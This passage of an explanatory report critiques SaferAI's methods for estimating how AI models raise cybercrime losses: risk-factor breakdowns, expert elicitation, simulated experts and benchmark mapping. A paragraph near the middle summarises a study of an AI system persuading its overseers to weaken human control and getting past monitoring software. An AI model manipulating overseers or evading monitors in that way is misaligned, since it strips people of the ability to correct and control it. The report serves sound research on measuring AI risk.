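This range describes uncertainty about the average annual loss and doesn't show how much losses vary from year to year. In the invented example, attackers succeed about 50 times a year without AI. If one success in 1,000 caused an extra $200 million of damage, the expected annual loss would double, but such an attack would happen only about once every 20 years. An expert who estimates the average damage from recent experience could easily leave such attacks out. Murray and colleagues accept that their method probably underestimates such risks and recommend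 modelling them separately.

The shape of the curves can also change the result in unintended ways. In two of SaferAI's nine scenarios, the estimated risk was lower with the AI systems of 2025 than without AI. SaferAI had used language models in place of human experts for these scenarios, and the models predicted that AI tools would partly hinder the attackers. But part of the estimated fall in risk arose because the models' ranges tended to be narrower and more symmetrical than those in the baseline, which lowered the average further.

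### Dividing the increase among the factors

When AI raises the estimated loss, a defender will want to know which factor is most responsible, but the dollar amount attributed to each factor depends on the order in which the analyst changes them. In the invented example, adding the extra attackers first raises the baseline loss by $2.0 million, while adding them last raises the loss by $4.9 million, because by then each attacker does more damage.

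SaferAI deals with this by using Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages a factor's contribution over every possible order. It applies them to the logarithm of the loss. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so a factor contributes the same amount in any order, and the method reduces to comparing the logarithms of the multipliers in the table:

| Risk factor (invented figures) | Multiplier | Natural logarithm | Share of the rise |
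|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 1.20 | 0.18 | 17% |
| Attempts per actor | 1.20 | 0.18 | 17% |
| Probability of success | 1.61 | 0.48 | 45% |
| Damage per success | 1.25 | 0.22 | 21% |
| Total | 2.90 | 1.06 | 100% |

The probability of success has the largest share, but it combines five steps that each contribute only 9%. If listed separately, these steps would be at the bottom of the table. The ranking therefore depends partly on how the analyst groups the factors.

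If defenders undid AI's effect on the five steps, returning each to 55%, the expected loss would fall from $29 million to $18 million. This would remove 58% of the increase, even though the steps' logarithmic share is 45%. For a defender with a limited budget, calculating the reduction in loss is more useful. The logarithmic shares are better for comparing scenarios of very different sizes, which is how SaferAI uses them.

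### How small errors compound

Multiplying the inputs compounds small errors just as it compounds small effects of AI. If experts overestimate the chance of success at each of the five steps by a tenth, their estimate of the chance of completing all five will be 61% too high, the same size as AI's effect in the example. A panel that made this error only when judging attackers with AI would report that AI had raised their chance of success by 61%, even if it hadn't helped them at all. If all eight inputs (actors, attempts, five steps and damage) were a tenth too high, the total would be 2.1 times the correct figure.

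The same experts judge all the steps, often from the same benchmark result, so they may well make the same mistake at each one. Unrelated errors would partly cancel, but shared ones can compound. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, a review of methods for breaking up estimates, warns that multiplying components is especially sensitive to correlated errors.

Some errors affect the baseline and the estimate with AI equally. If every step is 10% too high in both, the expected losses in dollars are wrong but the 2.9-fold increase is still right. This is a reason to trust the multiple more than the dollar amounts, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission trusted comparisons between similar reactors more than total risk. But in SaferAI's method, the baseline comes largely from past incidents and the estimates with AI come from experts, so their errors may differ.

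### Independence and fixed defences

SaferAI treats the main risk factors as independent of each other once the benchmark scores are given. One obvious problem, which Murray and colleagues point out, is that more attackers will probably try if attacks become more likely to succeed. In the invented example, the average damage per attempt doubles from about $10,000 to $20,000, while the number of criminals grows by only 20%. If criminals' income rises in proportion to the damage, each attempt becomes about twice as rewarding. Growth of 20% could still be right, since new groups need time and skilled people, but nothing in the equation connects the number of criminals to the reward. Experts can allow for this connection when they estimate the number of attackers, but to do it well they would need to know what the other estimates imply about profits.

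When experts are unsure about several steps for the same reason, the final range widens and the average rises. Suppose their average estimate for each of five steps is 55%, with a 90% range of 40% to 70%, and all their uncertainty comes from not knowing how well small companies protect themselves. The 90% range for the whole attack is then about 1% to 17%, instead of the 2.4% to 8.6% that unrelated uncertainties would give. The average chance of success rises from 5.0% to about 6.4%, because five high values raise the product more than five low values lower it. Without any expert changing an estimate, the expected loss before AI would be about $13 million instead of $10 million.

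The risk models also hold defences fixed as AI improves. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* justifies this by arguing that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders. Slower adoption would delay the defenders' response, but they could still do a lot over a year. SaferAI also assumes that attackers have full use of the AI model's dangerous abilities, either by getting around its safeguards or by using an open-weight model. It proposes that, once safeguards become more reliable, the models should include a factor for the chance of getting such access.

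Assuming fixed defences and unrestricted access tends to make the estimate too high, while leaving out unknown routes and rare disasters tends to make it too low. As with the 1975 reactor study, it is hard to say which errors are larger.

### Should experts estimate the steps or the outcome?

Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, has questioned the whole approach on the forum LessWrong. He expects better results from showing cybersecurity experts everything known about a new AI model and asking them directly how much damage it will cause in a year. The experts could then consider whatever they think is important, such as attacks multiplying once they become very profitable, defenders spending more as their losses grow, governments intervening, or attackers running out of easy targets. Roger thinks that leaving out a factor this large does more harm than estimating a single step badly.

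The invented example supports his view of how large these effects are. If higher profits attracted 50% more attackers, the expected loss with AI would be $44 million. If defenders brought the chance of success at every step back down to 55%, it would be $18 million. The difference of about $26 million is larger than the $19 million that the risk model attributes to AI.

Jakub Kryś of SaferAI replied that experts in its workshops found narrow questions easier to think about and agreed on them more readily. He argued that people answering a broad question may each have a different scenario in mind, so it is hard to tell whether they disagree about the facts or have interpreted the question differently. A single estimate of total damage also can't show which steps AI makes easier, which defenders need to know.

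Roger was unconvinced by the point about agreement. He argued that if experts agree on every step but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the steps fit together. An organisation that asks them only about the steps and combines the answers in its own way hides this disagreement. This seems right, and the published range hides it too, since the simulation varies the inputs but not the structure of the risk model. That is a reason to ask experts about the structure and the total as well, but it doesn't show that their direct estimates would be accurate, because estimating total damage requires them to weigh attackers, defenders and governments in their heads, where nobody can check the reasoning.

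The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Roger wants experts to explain their forecasts, with explicit models if they like, but objects to deriving the answer mechanically from narrow estimates. Kryś accepted that SaferAI's risk models are static and that this is probably their biggest drawback for now, since a single figure for attacks per actor can't capture how behaviour changes after a first attack. He was also unsure whether asking narrow questions still helps once SaferAI has combined the answers. Murray and colleagues had already noted that a detailed breakdown will miss some routes that an expert might have allowed for in a broader estimate. They stop splitting a step when choosing its parts would introduce more error than leaving it whole. This is common when there are data on how often the step succeeds but not on how attackers do it.

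### What research on forecasting suggests

Researchers have tested decomposition, or breaking an estimate into parts, on questions with known answers. One early study asked people how many packs of Polaroid film Americans had used in 1970. A person could guess the total or estimate several smaller quantities and multiply them. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) reanalysed two such studies. Decomposition improved accuracy on nine problems with extreme and very uncertain answers, but not on six problems without these features. It also improved estimates of extreme and uncertain quantities in their own experiments, in which 280 people made 1,078 estimates.

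These results support some parts of SaferAI's method more than others. Decomposition worked for large, unfamiliar quantities like annual damage in dollars, so splitting that damage into attackers, attempts, success and damage is probably a good idea. The chance of getting into a small company's network is neither extreme nor hard to picture, so there is little reason here to think that splitting it further would help. The comparison is loose, however, because Roger and Kryś disagree about how to structure the calculation, whereas everyone can agree how to calculate film sales from the number of cameras and the film used in each.

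*There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists three critics who argue that multiplying probabilities reliably makes events look too unlikely. Two mistakes described earlier would have this effect and make an estimate of AI risk falsely reassuring. One is forgetting that attackers who complete one step are more likely to complete the next, and the other is leaving out alternative routes.

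Research comparing simple and complex forecasting methods also suggests caution about adding detail. Green and Armstrong (2015) reviewed 32 papers with 97 comparisons and found none in which the balance of evidence showed that complexity improved accuracy. In the 25 papers with quantitative comparisons, complexity increased forecast error by 27% on average. But Green and Armstrong call a method simple if decision-makers can easily understand it, and the four-factor equation meets that standard. Their finding counts more strongly against a network with dozens of inputs, and against the most obvious remedy for the independence problem, which is to add more connections between factors and ask experts to estimate them. Kryś gave a similar reason for not adding them, saying that badly estimated connections might do more harm than good.

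In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) used a much smaller risk model. They studied self-spreading programs that destroy or lock data, and used three factors for each of five classes of attacker: whether they could launch such a program, whether they would be willing to, and how much damage it would do. They argue that a simple model makes it easier to see which assumptions drive the result. It also leaves researchers fewer choices that could influence the result unnoticed.

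Their risk model covers only the first major attack in a year, because that attack would change the risk of later ones, for example by prompting companies to improve their security. This avoids predicting how everyone would react, but it leaves out damage from later attacks. To check the model, they also asked cybersecurity experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) to estimate the total risk directly. Both methods suggested a large increase in risk if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to write the attack code that such a program needs. The risk model put the extra damage from the first attack at roughly $1–10 billion a year. In the direct estimates, which covered all such attacks in 2026, expected damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. These amounts measure different things, so they don't closely confirm each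 other. Only about 20 people answered each round of questions. The two sets of estimates were also not independent, because everyone who answered had received an earlier version of the report.

Halstead and Righetti point out that a systematic difference between the two kinds of estimate can show that experts disagree with the structure of the risk model. Kryś would also like to use direct estimates to find where SaferAI's breakdown is unrealistic, but says time and the cost of paying experts have so far prevented it. In the invented example, suppose the experts whose answers produced the $29 million estimate had directly estimated the total at $15 million. They might expect defenders to react, or might not have realised how quickly small increases multiply. An interviewer could ask which it was and correct the risk model or the direct estimate.

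## How are experts' judgements collected, and how far can they be trusted?

Most of the figures for AI's effect in a risk model are opinions. The people giving them may be overconfident, follow the most confident speaker, or answer a slightly different question from the one the researchers meant. Structured procedures for collecting opinions are meant to limit these problems. Many are based on the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see how the others answered, and then answer again. SaferAI uses a modified version called the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate).

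### Four answers and two rounds

Experts begin by working alone. SaferAI gives them baseline figures, incident reports and descriptions of about five benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, they imagine an AI model that can solve it but nothing harder, and estimate, for example, the probability that a criminal group with full use of that model would write working malware. Murray and colleagues specify that the imagined model solves the task more than nine times out of ten and mostly fails at harder ones. They also encourage experts to consider what else such a model could probably do, since an attack requires more skills than one task tests.

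SaferAI follows this protocol in collecting four answers for each estimate: a best guess, a lowest value, a highest value and the expert's confidence in the range. The protocol uses these answers to reduce overconfidence. People asked for a range that is 90% certain to contain the truth usually make it too narrow, so the 2018 guide that SaferAI follows, by Hemming and colleagues, recommends letting experts choose the range and then say how confident they are in it. An expert might give a range of 40% to 70% with 75% confidence, which leaves a 25% chance that the true value is outside the range.

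Next, a facilitator brings the experts together to compare their answers and reasons, though they don't have to agree. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) explains that the discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and encourage critical thinking, and cites research in which discussion made answers more accurate. The experts then revise their estimates, and the analyst combines the revised figures mathematically. SaferAI gives every expert equal weight.

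### Weighting experts by their accuracy

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed another way of combining answers, called the classical model, which gives more weight to experts who have shown that they estimate well. All the experts first answer test questions whose answers the analyst knows but they don't. Members of a ransomware panel, for example, might estimate what share of victims paid a ransom in a certain year. For each question, they give a low value that they think the true answer has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value it is equally likely to fall above or below, and a high value it has a 5% chance of exceeding.

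The analyst then calculates a calibration score, which is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. With 20 test questions, about two true answers should fall outside a well-calibrated expert's ranges. An expert with exactly the expected pattern scores 1. If six answers fall outside, half too high and half too low, the score is about 0.10. If ten do, split the same way, it is about 0.0001. The analyst multiplies this score by a second score, which is higher for narrower ranges, to get the expert's weight. Experts with very poor calibration usually get no weight. Narrow ranges can't make up for poor calibration, because the second score varies much less than the first.

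The two approaches are compatible, since a panel can hold an IDEA discussion and then use Cooke's weights. SaferAI gave its experts simple calibration exercises, but only as training. Suitable test questions are hard to find. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* acknowledges that no verifiable data link a benchmark score to a change in a risk factor, so the questions would have to be about something else, such as past cybercrime. Experts who answer those questions well may still be poor judges of what an AI model can do.

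Test questions would still be worth asking, because experts who give ranges that are far too narrow on one subject probably do the same on others. But they would lengthen an already long questionnaire. In a small panel, Cooke's method can also give almost all the weight to one or two people, so the result depends on even fewer experts.

### The Cybench pilot

SaferAI first tried the IDEA protocol on AI benchmarks in a pilot study published in March 2025. The study used Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions. The time the fastest human team took to solve each puzzle is a rough measure of its difficulty. The experts considered five puzzles, with times from 7 minutes to 5.5 hours. They estimated the chance of success at a single step of an attack on a large company, the step where criminals who have got in with a targeted email must create and install malware. SaferAI told them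 that the chance without AI was 25%, a figure from professional forecasters.

Of the 20 experts SaferAI invited, 11 accepted. Two then couldn't attend, and two more left after the first hour of a two-hour online workshop, so seven answered every question. SaferAI also removed the answers of two people who, as later conversations confirmed, had misunderstood the question. Only five usable estimates remained for the fourth puzzle, which had taken the fastest human team about four hours:

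| Expert | Discussion group | Estimate before discussion | Estimate after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 55% | 60% |
| 3 | A | 40% | 55% |
| 4 | A | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | B | 35% | 33% |
| 7 | B | 32% | 33% |

The experts had split into two groups to keep the discussions manageable. Members of group A argued that many criminals have limited technical skills, so a model that could solve such puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought the puzzles were too tidy to be a good guide to real malware, which involves many connected problems, and that few criminals know how to use a language model well.

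Discussion narrowed the differences within each group but widened the gap between the groups' averages from 18 percentage points to 25. The overall average after discussion was 48%, a figure that nobody in either group had given. Because members of each group had persuaded each other, their estimates were also no longer independent, so the five estimates are in some ways closer to two independent ones.

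Murray and colleagues regard the split as a useful discovery. It suggested that the greatest uncertainty might be about what a benchmark result means for real attacks, and that more puzzles of the same kind wouldn't reduce it. They are right that an average alone would have hidden the split. The discussion could also correct apparent mistakes. For the easiest puzzle, one expert first gave a 75% chance of success, while everybody else gave between 25% and 35%. That expert then lowered the estimate to 30%.

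The final estimates were that the models of the time raised the chance of success from 25% to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest puzzles would raise it to 40–65%. Some of this rise may come from the order of the questions. The puzzles became steadily harder, and some participants said afterwards that they had felt inclined to raise their estimates each time. Participants had only seven and a half minutes to read about each puzzle and make their first estimate, then five minutes for discussion.

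Participants asked how strong the company's defences were, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve a puzzle reliably or had done so only once. SaferAI's later rule about succeeding nine times out of ten settles the last question, but an expert may have to assume answers to the others before giving a number.

### Nine experts and fifty estimates each

For the larger study it published in December 2025, SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They worked on one of the study's nine scenarios, in which criminals use ransomware against small companies. Each expert had to give 50 best guesses, one for each of ten risk factors at five levels of AI capability, with ranges and written reasons. They then had to revise these after an online workshop in which superforecasters led the discussion. Murray and colleagues estimate that a single risk model takes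 up to a month of part-time work, even though they left out steps that already succeeded at least 85% of the time without AI.

The longer schedule dealt with the pilot's time pressure, but the answers still contained some warning signs. SaferAI checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average, since an expert who disagrees with eight colleagues normally has a reason to be less certain. The correlation between range width and distance from the average would be 1 if they rose in step and 0 if they were unrelated. It ran from 0.08 to 0.8 across the experts, with an average of 0.38. Some experts apparently took little account of disagreement when deciding how sure to be.

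This is a weaker check than Cooke's, because it compares experts with each other instead of with the truth. An expert who knows something the others don't can give an estimate far from the rest and still be right to be confident. SaferAI notes that all nine experts might be far from the true value, in which case even a perfect correlation would not be reassuring.

Another expert gave a value for one risk factor that was only a third of the baseline, which would mean that AI makes attackers much worse off. SaferAI suspects that this person ignored the baseline. One expert gave identical answers for all five tasks connected with one factor, although a model that can solve harder tasks should presumably help attackers more. This could be carelessness, but a member of the pilot's group B might reasonably think that solving harder puzzles makes no difference to, say, the damage from a successful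 attack. The expert's written reasons are a better guide to which explanation is right than the numbers are.

In SaferAI's defence, nine people each gave 50 estimates per round, and a few odd answers among about 450 are unsurprising. SaferAI also found and published these problems itself, whereas an informal judgement by two or three company employees leaves no comparable record to inspect. Still, SaferAI could only look for answers that were inconsistent with the baseline or with each other, so it would miss a mistaken estimate that was consistent with both.

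The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%. If a step already succeeds 55% of the time, AI can make it succeed at most about 1.8 times as often, but an expert could predict 50 times as many attackers. Disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks became harder and the experts had less experience to draw on.

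### When one expert outweighs eight

Suppose eight experts say AI will multiply the number of attacks by 1.5, and a ninth says by 50. The median is 1.5, but the mean is 6.9, and 81% of it comes from the ninth expert's estimate. Someone who reads only the mean will think the panel expects a large increase, although eight of its nine members expect a modest one.

It also matters who happens to be on the panel. Imagine that one in nine of all qualified experts would say 50, that the rest would say 1.5, and that researchers pick nine at random:

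| Panel members who say 50 | Chance of such a panel | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| One | 39% | 6.9 | 1.5 |
| Two | 19% | 12.3 | 1.5 |

Equally careful researchers could therefore publish a 50% increase or a twelvefold one from the same expert answers. The median is far more stable, but it would still be 1.5 if four of the nine experts said 50, and ignoring that many of them would be reckless.

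A good argument for using the mean is that, if each expert is equally likely to be right, there is a one in nine chance of a fiftyfold increase, and any calculation of expected losses has to include it. SaferAI's simulation in effect includes this chance, because it draws on each expert equally often. In its results for human experts, the mean total risk was above the middle half of the simulated values because a minority of very high values pulled it up. Those values may have come from a few pessimistic experts or from several experts who gave wide ranges.

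The argument assumes that the experts are equally credible, which nobody has tested. Readers should at least be able to see the mean, the median and each expert's estimate. If removing one expert's estimate of 50 changes the result from 6.9 to 1.5, the most useful next step is probably to ask that expert the reasons for it.

Murray and colleagues defended the pilot's small sample by pointing out that leading experts with enough spare time are hard to find. They cited Akins, Tolson and Cole (2005), who concluded that a small panel can be reliable when a field has few experts, but also noted that Delphi studies with fewer than ten people are rare. A small panel can be good at identifying arguments, since two people were enough to present group B's case, but measuring how widely experts share a view takes many more people.

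### Who takes part, and which question they answer

A larger panel would still be misleading if the people who agree to join differ from those who decline. SaferAI calls its nine experts a convenience sample, and 34 of the people it approached did not take part. Suppose the nine expected, on average, that AI would triple the damage, while the other 34 would have averaged 1.5 times. The average for all 43 would be 1.8 times. The panel's estimate could just as easily be too low. People who worry about AI may be keener to take part, but those who see the most attacks may be too busy.

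The analysts who assessed American nuclear plants in the 1980s aimed to choose experts with diverse opinions, which is harder when only one in five of the people invited accepts. SaferAI replies that the subject requires knowledge of both AI and cybersecurity, so few people qualify. A random sample of security professionals would include many who had never looked at an AI benchmark. The pilot's participants included Lukošiūtė and Swanda, who had argued that existing AI models posed only a moderate cyber risk, so it did not attract only people who expected the worst. An easy way to learn more would be to ask the people who decline just two or three of the fifty questions.

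Experts can have close ties to the researchers who survey them. For *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026) asked nine participants about situations in which an AI system might persuade the people overseeing AI to make decisions that weaken human control. They excluded the answers of one participant, who gave no written reasons. Six of the nine had also commented on drafts of the paper. Two of these six, Malcolm Murray and Jakub Kryś, had worked on SaferAI's cyber estimates, and the study used a method adapted from SaferAI's.

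People who have commented on a draft understand the questions better than strangers would. But they may also have absorbed the draft's way of dividing up the problem, so their answers are a poor test of whether that division makes sense. They still disagreed when they ranked five scenarios by risk, with almost every scenario receiving every rank from at least one person.

Participants disagreed partly because they read the questions differently. Those who gave low estimates tended to focus on the obstacles an AI system would face, such as monitoring software that might detect an attempt at persuasion. Those who gave high estimates seemed to assume that the system had already overcome these obstacles. For one scenario, a participant thought persuasion would raise the chance of a bad decision by less than 5 percentage points, because monitors would catch the problem anyway, while several others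 put the increase at more than 30 points.

Two experts who agree on the underlying estimates can still give very different answers if they interpret the question differently. Suppose both think that an AI system has a 10% chance of getting past the monitors and that, if it does, its persuasion raises the chance of a bad decision by 40 percentage points. The expert who factors in the chance of getting past the monitors will answer 4 points, and the one who assumes the system has already done so will answer 40. The average, 22 points, would be wrong under either interpretation.

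Levy and colleagues recommend stating which safeguards are in place, asking for separate estimates under different assumptions, and letting experts compare their assumptions in an IDEA discussion. They had not held one because the participants had too little time. Some participants seemed to differ about how persuasive AI can be, so better wording would not remove all the disagreement. But researchers can't tell how much of the disagreement is real until they clear up the misunderstandings.

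The researchers also had trouble deciding how finely to divide the questions, a problem SaferAI faces too when it breaks attacks into steps. Their first version asked about every variable, and participants found it too long and difficult. The second asked for one overall judgement of each scenario, but participants had to keep too much in mind, and the researchers couldn't tell what the answers were based on. The final version asked separately about a few broad factors, and no participants complained about it.

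Researchers who drop answers because of a misunderstanding, as SaferAI did in the pilot, should set the rule for exclusion before they see the numbers. Otherwise they can easily notice misunderstandings mainly in answers that look strange. SaferAI had a sound reason to drop two participants' answers, because their misinterpretation became clear in conversation, and it published the remaining estimates in anonymous form. But the pilot had so few participants that removing two changed the sample considerably.

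### AI models as simulated experts

The nine scenarios require thousands of estimates, far more than SaferAI could get from human experts. For eight of the nine, it used Claude Sonnet 4.5, an AI model from 2025, instead of a human panel. SaferAI described five imaginary cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds and instructed the model to answer as each in turn. For each estimate, the model was told to first work out what the benchmark task required, then propose a range, look for signs of over- or under-confidence, and consider whether the result was realistic. SaferAI used only one round because a second did not noticeably improve the estimates.

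SaferAI compared the simulated experts with the human panel on the ransomware scenario. Their probability estimates differed by 6% on average and never by more than 15%. The simulated estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by as much as 70%. If two quantities are each 70% too low, their product is 9% of what it should be, an elevenfold error. The human panel's estimate of the total increase in risk was in some cases more than ten times the simulated one.

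A few very high human estimates may account for part of the gap, and no one knows the true figure, so the gap doesn't prove that the simulated experts were wrong. SaferAI accepts that the simulated totals may be systematically too low, which is a reason for caution about the two scenarios in which AI appeared to reduce the risk.

The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the humans did. One model given descriptions of five experts is a poor substitute for five people, because any error the model learned in training is likely to affect all five answers. Their close agreement could make the estimate look more certain than it is.

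In some cases the simulated experts predicted that an AI model would help attackers less if it could solve a harder task, even though the instructions said it could solve all the easier ones too. SaferAI suggests that it may have ranked some of the tasks wrongly, which could explain these answers. The human experts' estimates rose more consistently with task difficulty, but they are not necessarily better. SaferAI notes that the humans saw all the tasks together, which may have encouraged them to raise their estimates steadily, as some participants in the pilot felt they had done.

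SaferAI supports the method with several other tests. The model's estimates reflected the difficulty of Cybench puzzles and changed sensibly when the researchers varied the attackers' skill or the strength of the defences. They also followed a pattern similar to the estimates from the more cautious of two groups of human experts. When SaferAI used two benchmarks to describe the same AI systems, the estimates differed by at most 3.6 percentage points. These are reasonable checks on consistency, but a model that always underestimated the number of attackers by the same proportion could pass nearly all of them. One human expert also checked all the simulated estimates of AI's effect for implausible values. However, SaferAI warns in another context that reviewers who see finished figures may be drawn towards them, and the same could happen here.

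The main argument for simulated experts is that they are fast and cheap. SaferAI argues that they only need to match human forecasters to be useful, which should become easier as AI improves. For now, it advises against using their exact numbers in decisions and recommends using their estimates mainly for comparisons, such as deciding which risks deserve attention first. But comparisons can mislead too. If the simulated experts underestimate quantities but judge probabilities about as humans do, AI will seem to help attackers mainly by making each attack more likely to succeed, and defenders may prepare too little for a rise in the number of attacks.

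## What do test scores measure, and in what units is harm counted?

SaferAI's experts judged hypothetical AI models, each defined by the hardest test task it could solve. SaferAI then had to decide which one a real model most resembled. At the end of the calculation, it expressed all the harm from an attack in dollars. Both conversions lose information, sometimes enough to change the conclusion.

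### From a benchmark to five tasks

SaferAI relies on benchmarks because, as Murray and colleagues explain, they are cheap and testers can run them on every new model, whereas an uplift trial soon goes out of date. SaferAI considered 24 cybersecurity benchmarks and rejected most of them. Many use multiple-choice questions, which don't resemble a real attack. Others use an AI model to mark the answers, so old and new scores can't be compared if the marker changes. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* uses two.

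Cybench, the benchmark from the pilot study, has 40 hacking puzzles in fields such as cryptography and web security. BountyBench has 40 real flaws from programmes that reward people for reporting them. A model can try to find a flaw, exploit it or repair it. SaferAI uses the results for finding flaws because it considers that the hardest of the three tasks.

The experts' questions make sense only if the tasks are ranked by difficulty. For Cybench, SaferAI uses the fastest human team's time. BountyBench has no such measure, and the size of the reward turned out to be a poor guide to difficulty. SaferAI therefore had an AI model rank the tasks in four ways: giving each a difficulty score, estimating how long a person would need, repeatedly picking the easiest task left, and repeatedly picking the hardest. It merged the four lists with a Borda count, which in effect adds up each task's positions.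 A task ranked 5th, 9th, 6th and 12th totals 32 and counts as easier than one that totals 40. A cybersecurity expert ranked some of the tasks as a check. This matters because merging the lists would not remove a mistake that the AI model made in all four.

SaferAI then chose five tasks from each list for its human experts, spread over the range of difficulty, and ten for its simulated experts. The human experts' tasks had these ranks, where 1 is the easiest:

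| Rung of the ladder | Cybench (42 ranked tasks) | BountyBench (47 ranked tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 11 | 16 |
| 3 | 24 | 31 |
| 4 | 34 | 42 |
| 5 | 38 | 47 |

The lists are longer than 40 because SaferAI ranked two extra puzzles from Cybench's public code and counted 47 tasks in BountyBench.

### Placing a real model on the ladder

Real models don't solve tasks in order of difficulty. The best BountyBench result that SaferAI knew of in late 2025 came from OpenAI's o3, running in the company's Codex programming tool. It found five flaws, ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 in difficulty. Rating o3 by the hardest task it solved would put it at 41, although it had failed at most of the easier tasks.

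SaferAI instead adds the ranks of the tasks o3 solved, which gives 113. It then adds up the ranks of all the tasks, starting from the easiest, and stops before the total passes 113. Ranks 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding rank 15 would make 120, so SaferAI treats o3 as able to solve task 14 and everything easier. But o3 had solved only two of the 14 easiest tasks, along with three much harder ones. A model that reliably solves the first 14 tasks and nothing harder may poorly represent one that fails many easy tasks but occasionally finds a very difficult flaw, since an attacker may need only one such flaw.

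Task 14 was not one of the five tasks that the human experts considered, so SaferAI rounded down to the nearest one they did consider. It chose a flaw in a program called LibreChat, which it ranks 13th in one place and 16th in another. If 16th is correct, SaferAI should have rounded down to task 3, and the human panel's estimate for the AI of the time is based on a more capable model than it should be.

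Rounding also affects the estimates based on Cybench. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved about 20 puzzles, which SaferAI treats as the 20 easiest. The hardest of these took the fastest human team 45 minutes. After rounding down, the simulated experts' estimate is for a model that can solve a 43-minute puzzle, while the human experts' estimate is for one that can solve only an 11-minute puzzle. The human panel still estimated a higher total risk, so the two panels disagree by more than the difference between their estimates.

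SaferAI checked the Cybench placement in two other ways, using the model's success rates on easy, medium and hard puzzles, and got almost the same answer. This is weak confirmation, because any result between 11 and 23 puzzles would give the human experts the same rung. Murray and colleagues' method allows estimates between the rungs, which would use more of the information in the test result.

### What the tasks leave out

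If a model solves 20 of 40 tasks, its success rate on all tasks of the same kind could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 65%, because 40 tasks is a small sample. Repeating the test shows how consistent the model is on those 40 tasks, but not whether it would have done better on 40 others.

The estimated risk also stops rising once models can solve the hardest task used in the estimate, however much they improve after that. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of Cybench in 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved about half in 2025. Once models reach that limit, SaferAI would need a harder benchmark and a new round of questions to experts.

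A more basic problem is that some steps of an attack have little to do with either benchmark. Neither tests social engineering (deceiving people into giving away access or money), yet one of SaferAI's nine scenarios is fraud with altered invoices sent by email. SaferAI assumes that a model's hacking ability partly indicates its other abilities.

Members of the human panel questioned this assumption when discussing ransom negotiations. They said that the abilities of older models tended to rise together because most of those abilities came from general training on text. A model that wrote good code would therefore also negotiate well. Developers now rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. This can make a model much better at mathematics and programming without making it much better at writing. If the panel members are right, a higher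 Cybench score is weaker evidence of skill at deception than it was a few years ago.

Adding a benchmark for persuasion would help, but combining benchmarks gives experts many more cases to consider. SaferAI links each risk factor to only one benchmark. With two benchmarks, each with five tasks ranked by difficulty, an expert would have to consider 25 combinations for each factor instead of five tasks. SaferAI suggests asking only about the combinations most likely to matter.

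### Scores that depend on the tester

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which individual improvements to prompts or tools raised a model's scores about as much as switching to a much larger model. Weak elicitation can therefore lead evaluators to place a model at too low a capability level.

Safeguards can have the same effect. If testers count a model's refusals as failures, the score measures what an ordinary user can get from the model. SaferAI's risk models assume attackers who have got past the safeguards, so they need scores that are unaffected by refusals.

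Generous testing conditions can cause the opposite error. The BountyBench result for o3 allowed three attempts at each task. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 40% of the time on one attempt will succeed at least once in three attempts 78% of the time. SaferAI's experts, however, were imagining a model that solves the task more than 90% of the time. Whether the success rate for one attempt or for several is more relevant depends on the step. Someone cracking a stolen file at home can keep trying, but someone inside a company's network may set off an alarm with the first failure.

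STREAM is a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, which McCaslin and colleagues wrote in consultation with 23 experts. Developers who follow it report their prompting methods, tools, limits on computing time and active safeguards, as well as the number of test runs and the uncertainty in the score. The standard covers only reporting, so a developer could get full marks for a perfect description of a poor test, though readers could then see that the test was poor.

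### Human time as a unit

The time a person needs for a task is an appealing measure of difficulty because it applies to almost any kind of work. But SaferAI acknowledges that Cybench's times are noisy. A puzzle may take hours because it is tedious rather than hard, and the fastest team may have been lucky or seen a similar puzzle before.

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, applies the same unit to a wider range of tasks. Its "time horizon" is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long skilled people take to do it. This puts models from different years on a single scale. However, two tasks that each take a person four hours may differ greatly in difficulty for an AI model if one is routine typing and the other needs an original idea. A model with a four-hour time horizon would also complete five four-hour tasks in a row only about 3% of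 the time, if its failures were unrelated.

The unit also becomes harder to use as models improve, because testers need longer tasks and have to time people doing them. In May 2026 METR said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Even a perfect measurement would not show how much harm a model could do, since building an online shop and writing a piece of malware might each take a programmer 16 hours.

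Attackers also care about time, and some researchers estimate the resources each step of an attack requires instead of its chance of success. Suppose AI cuts the time needed to write malware from 40 hours to 4 but leaves the malware's chance of working at 60%. A risk model that includes only each step's chance of success would not reflect the change. Murray and colleagues prefer probabilities because estimating resources requires converting between time, money and knowledge. They account for attacks that need fewer resources by raising the number of attempts, and they accept that a model based only on resources may offer a simpler idea of uplift.

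### Comparing models with people

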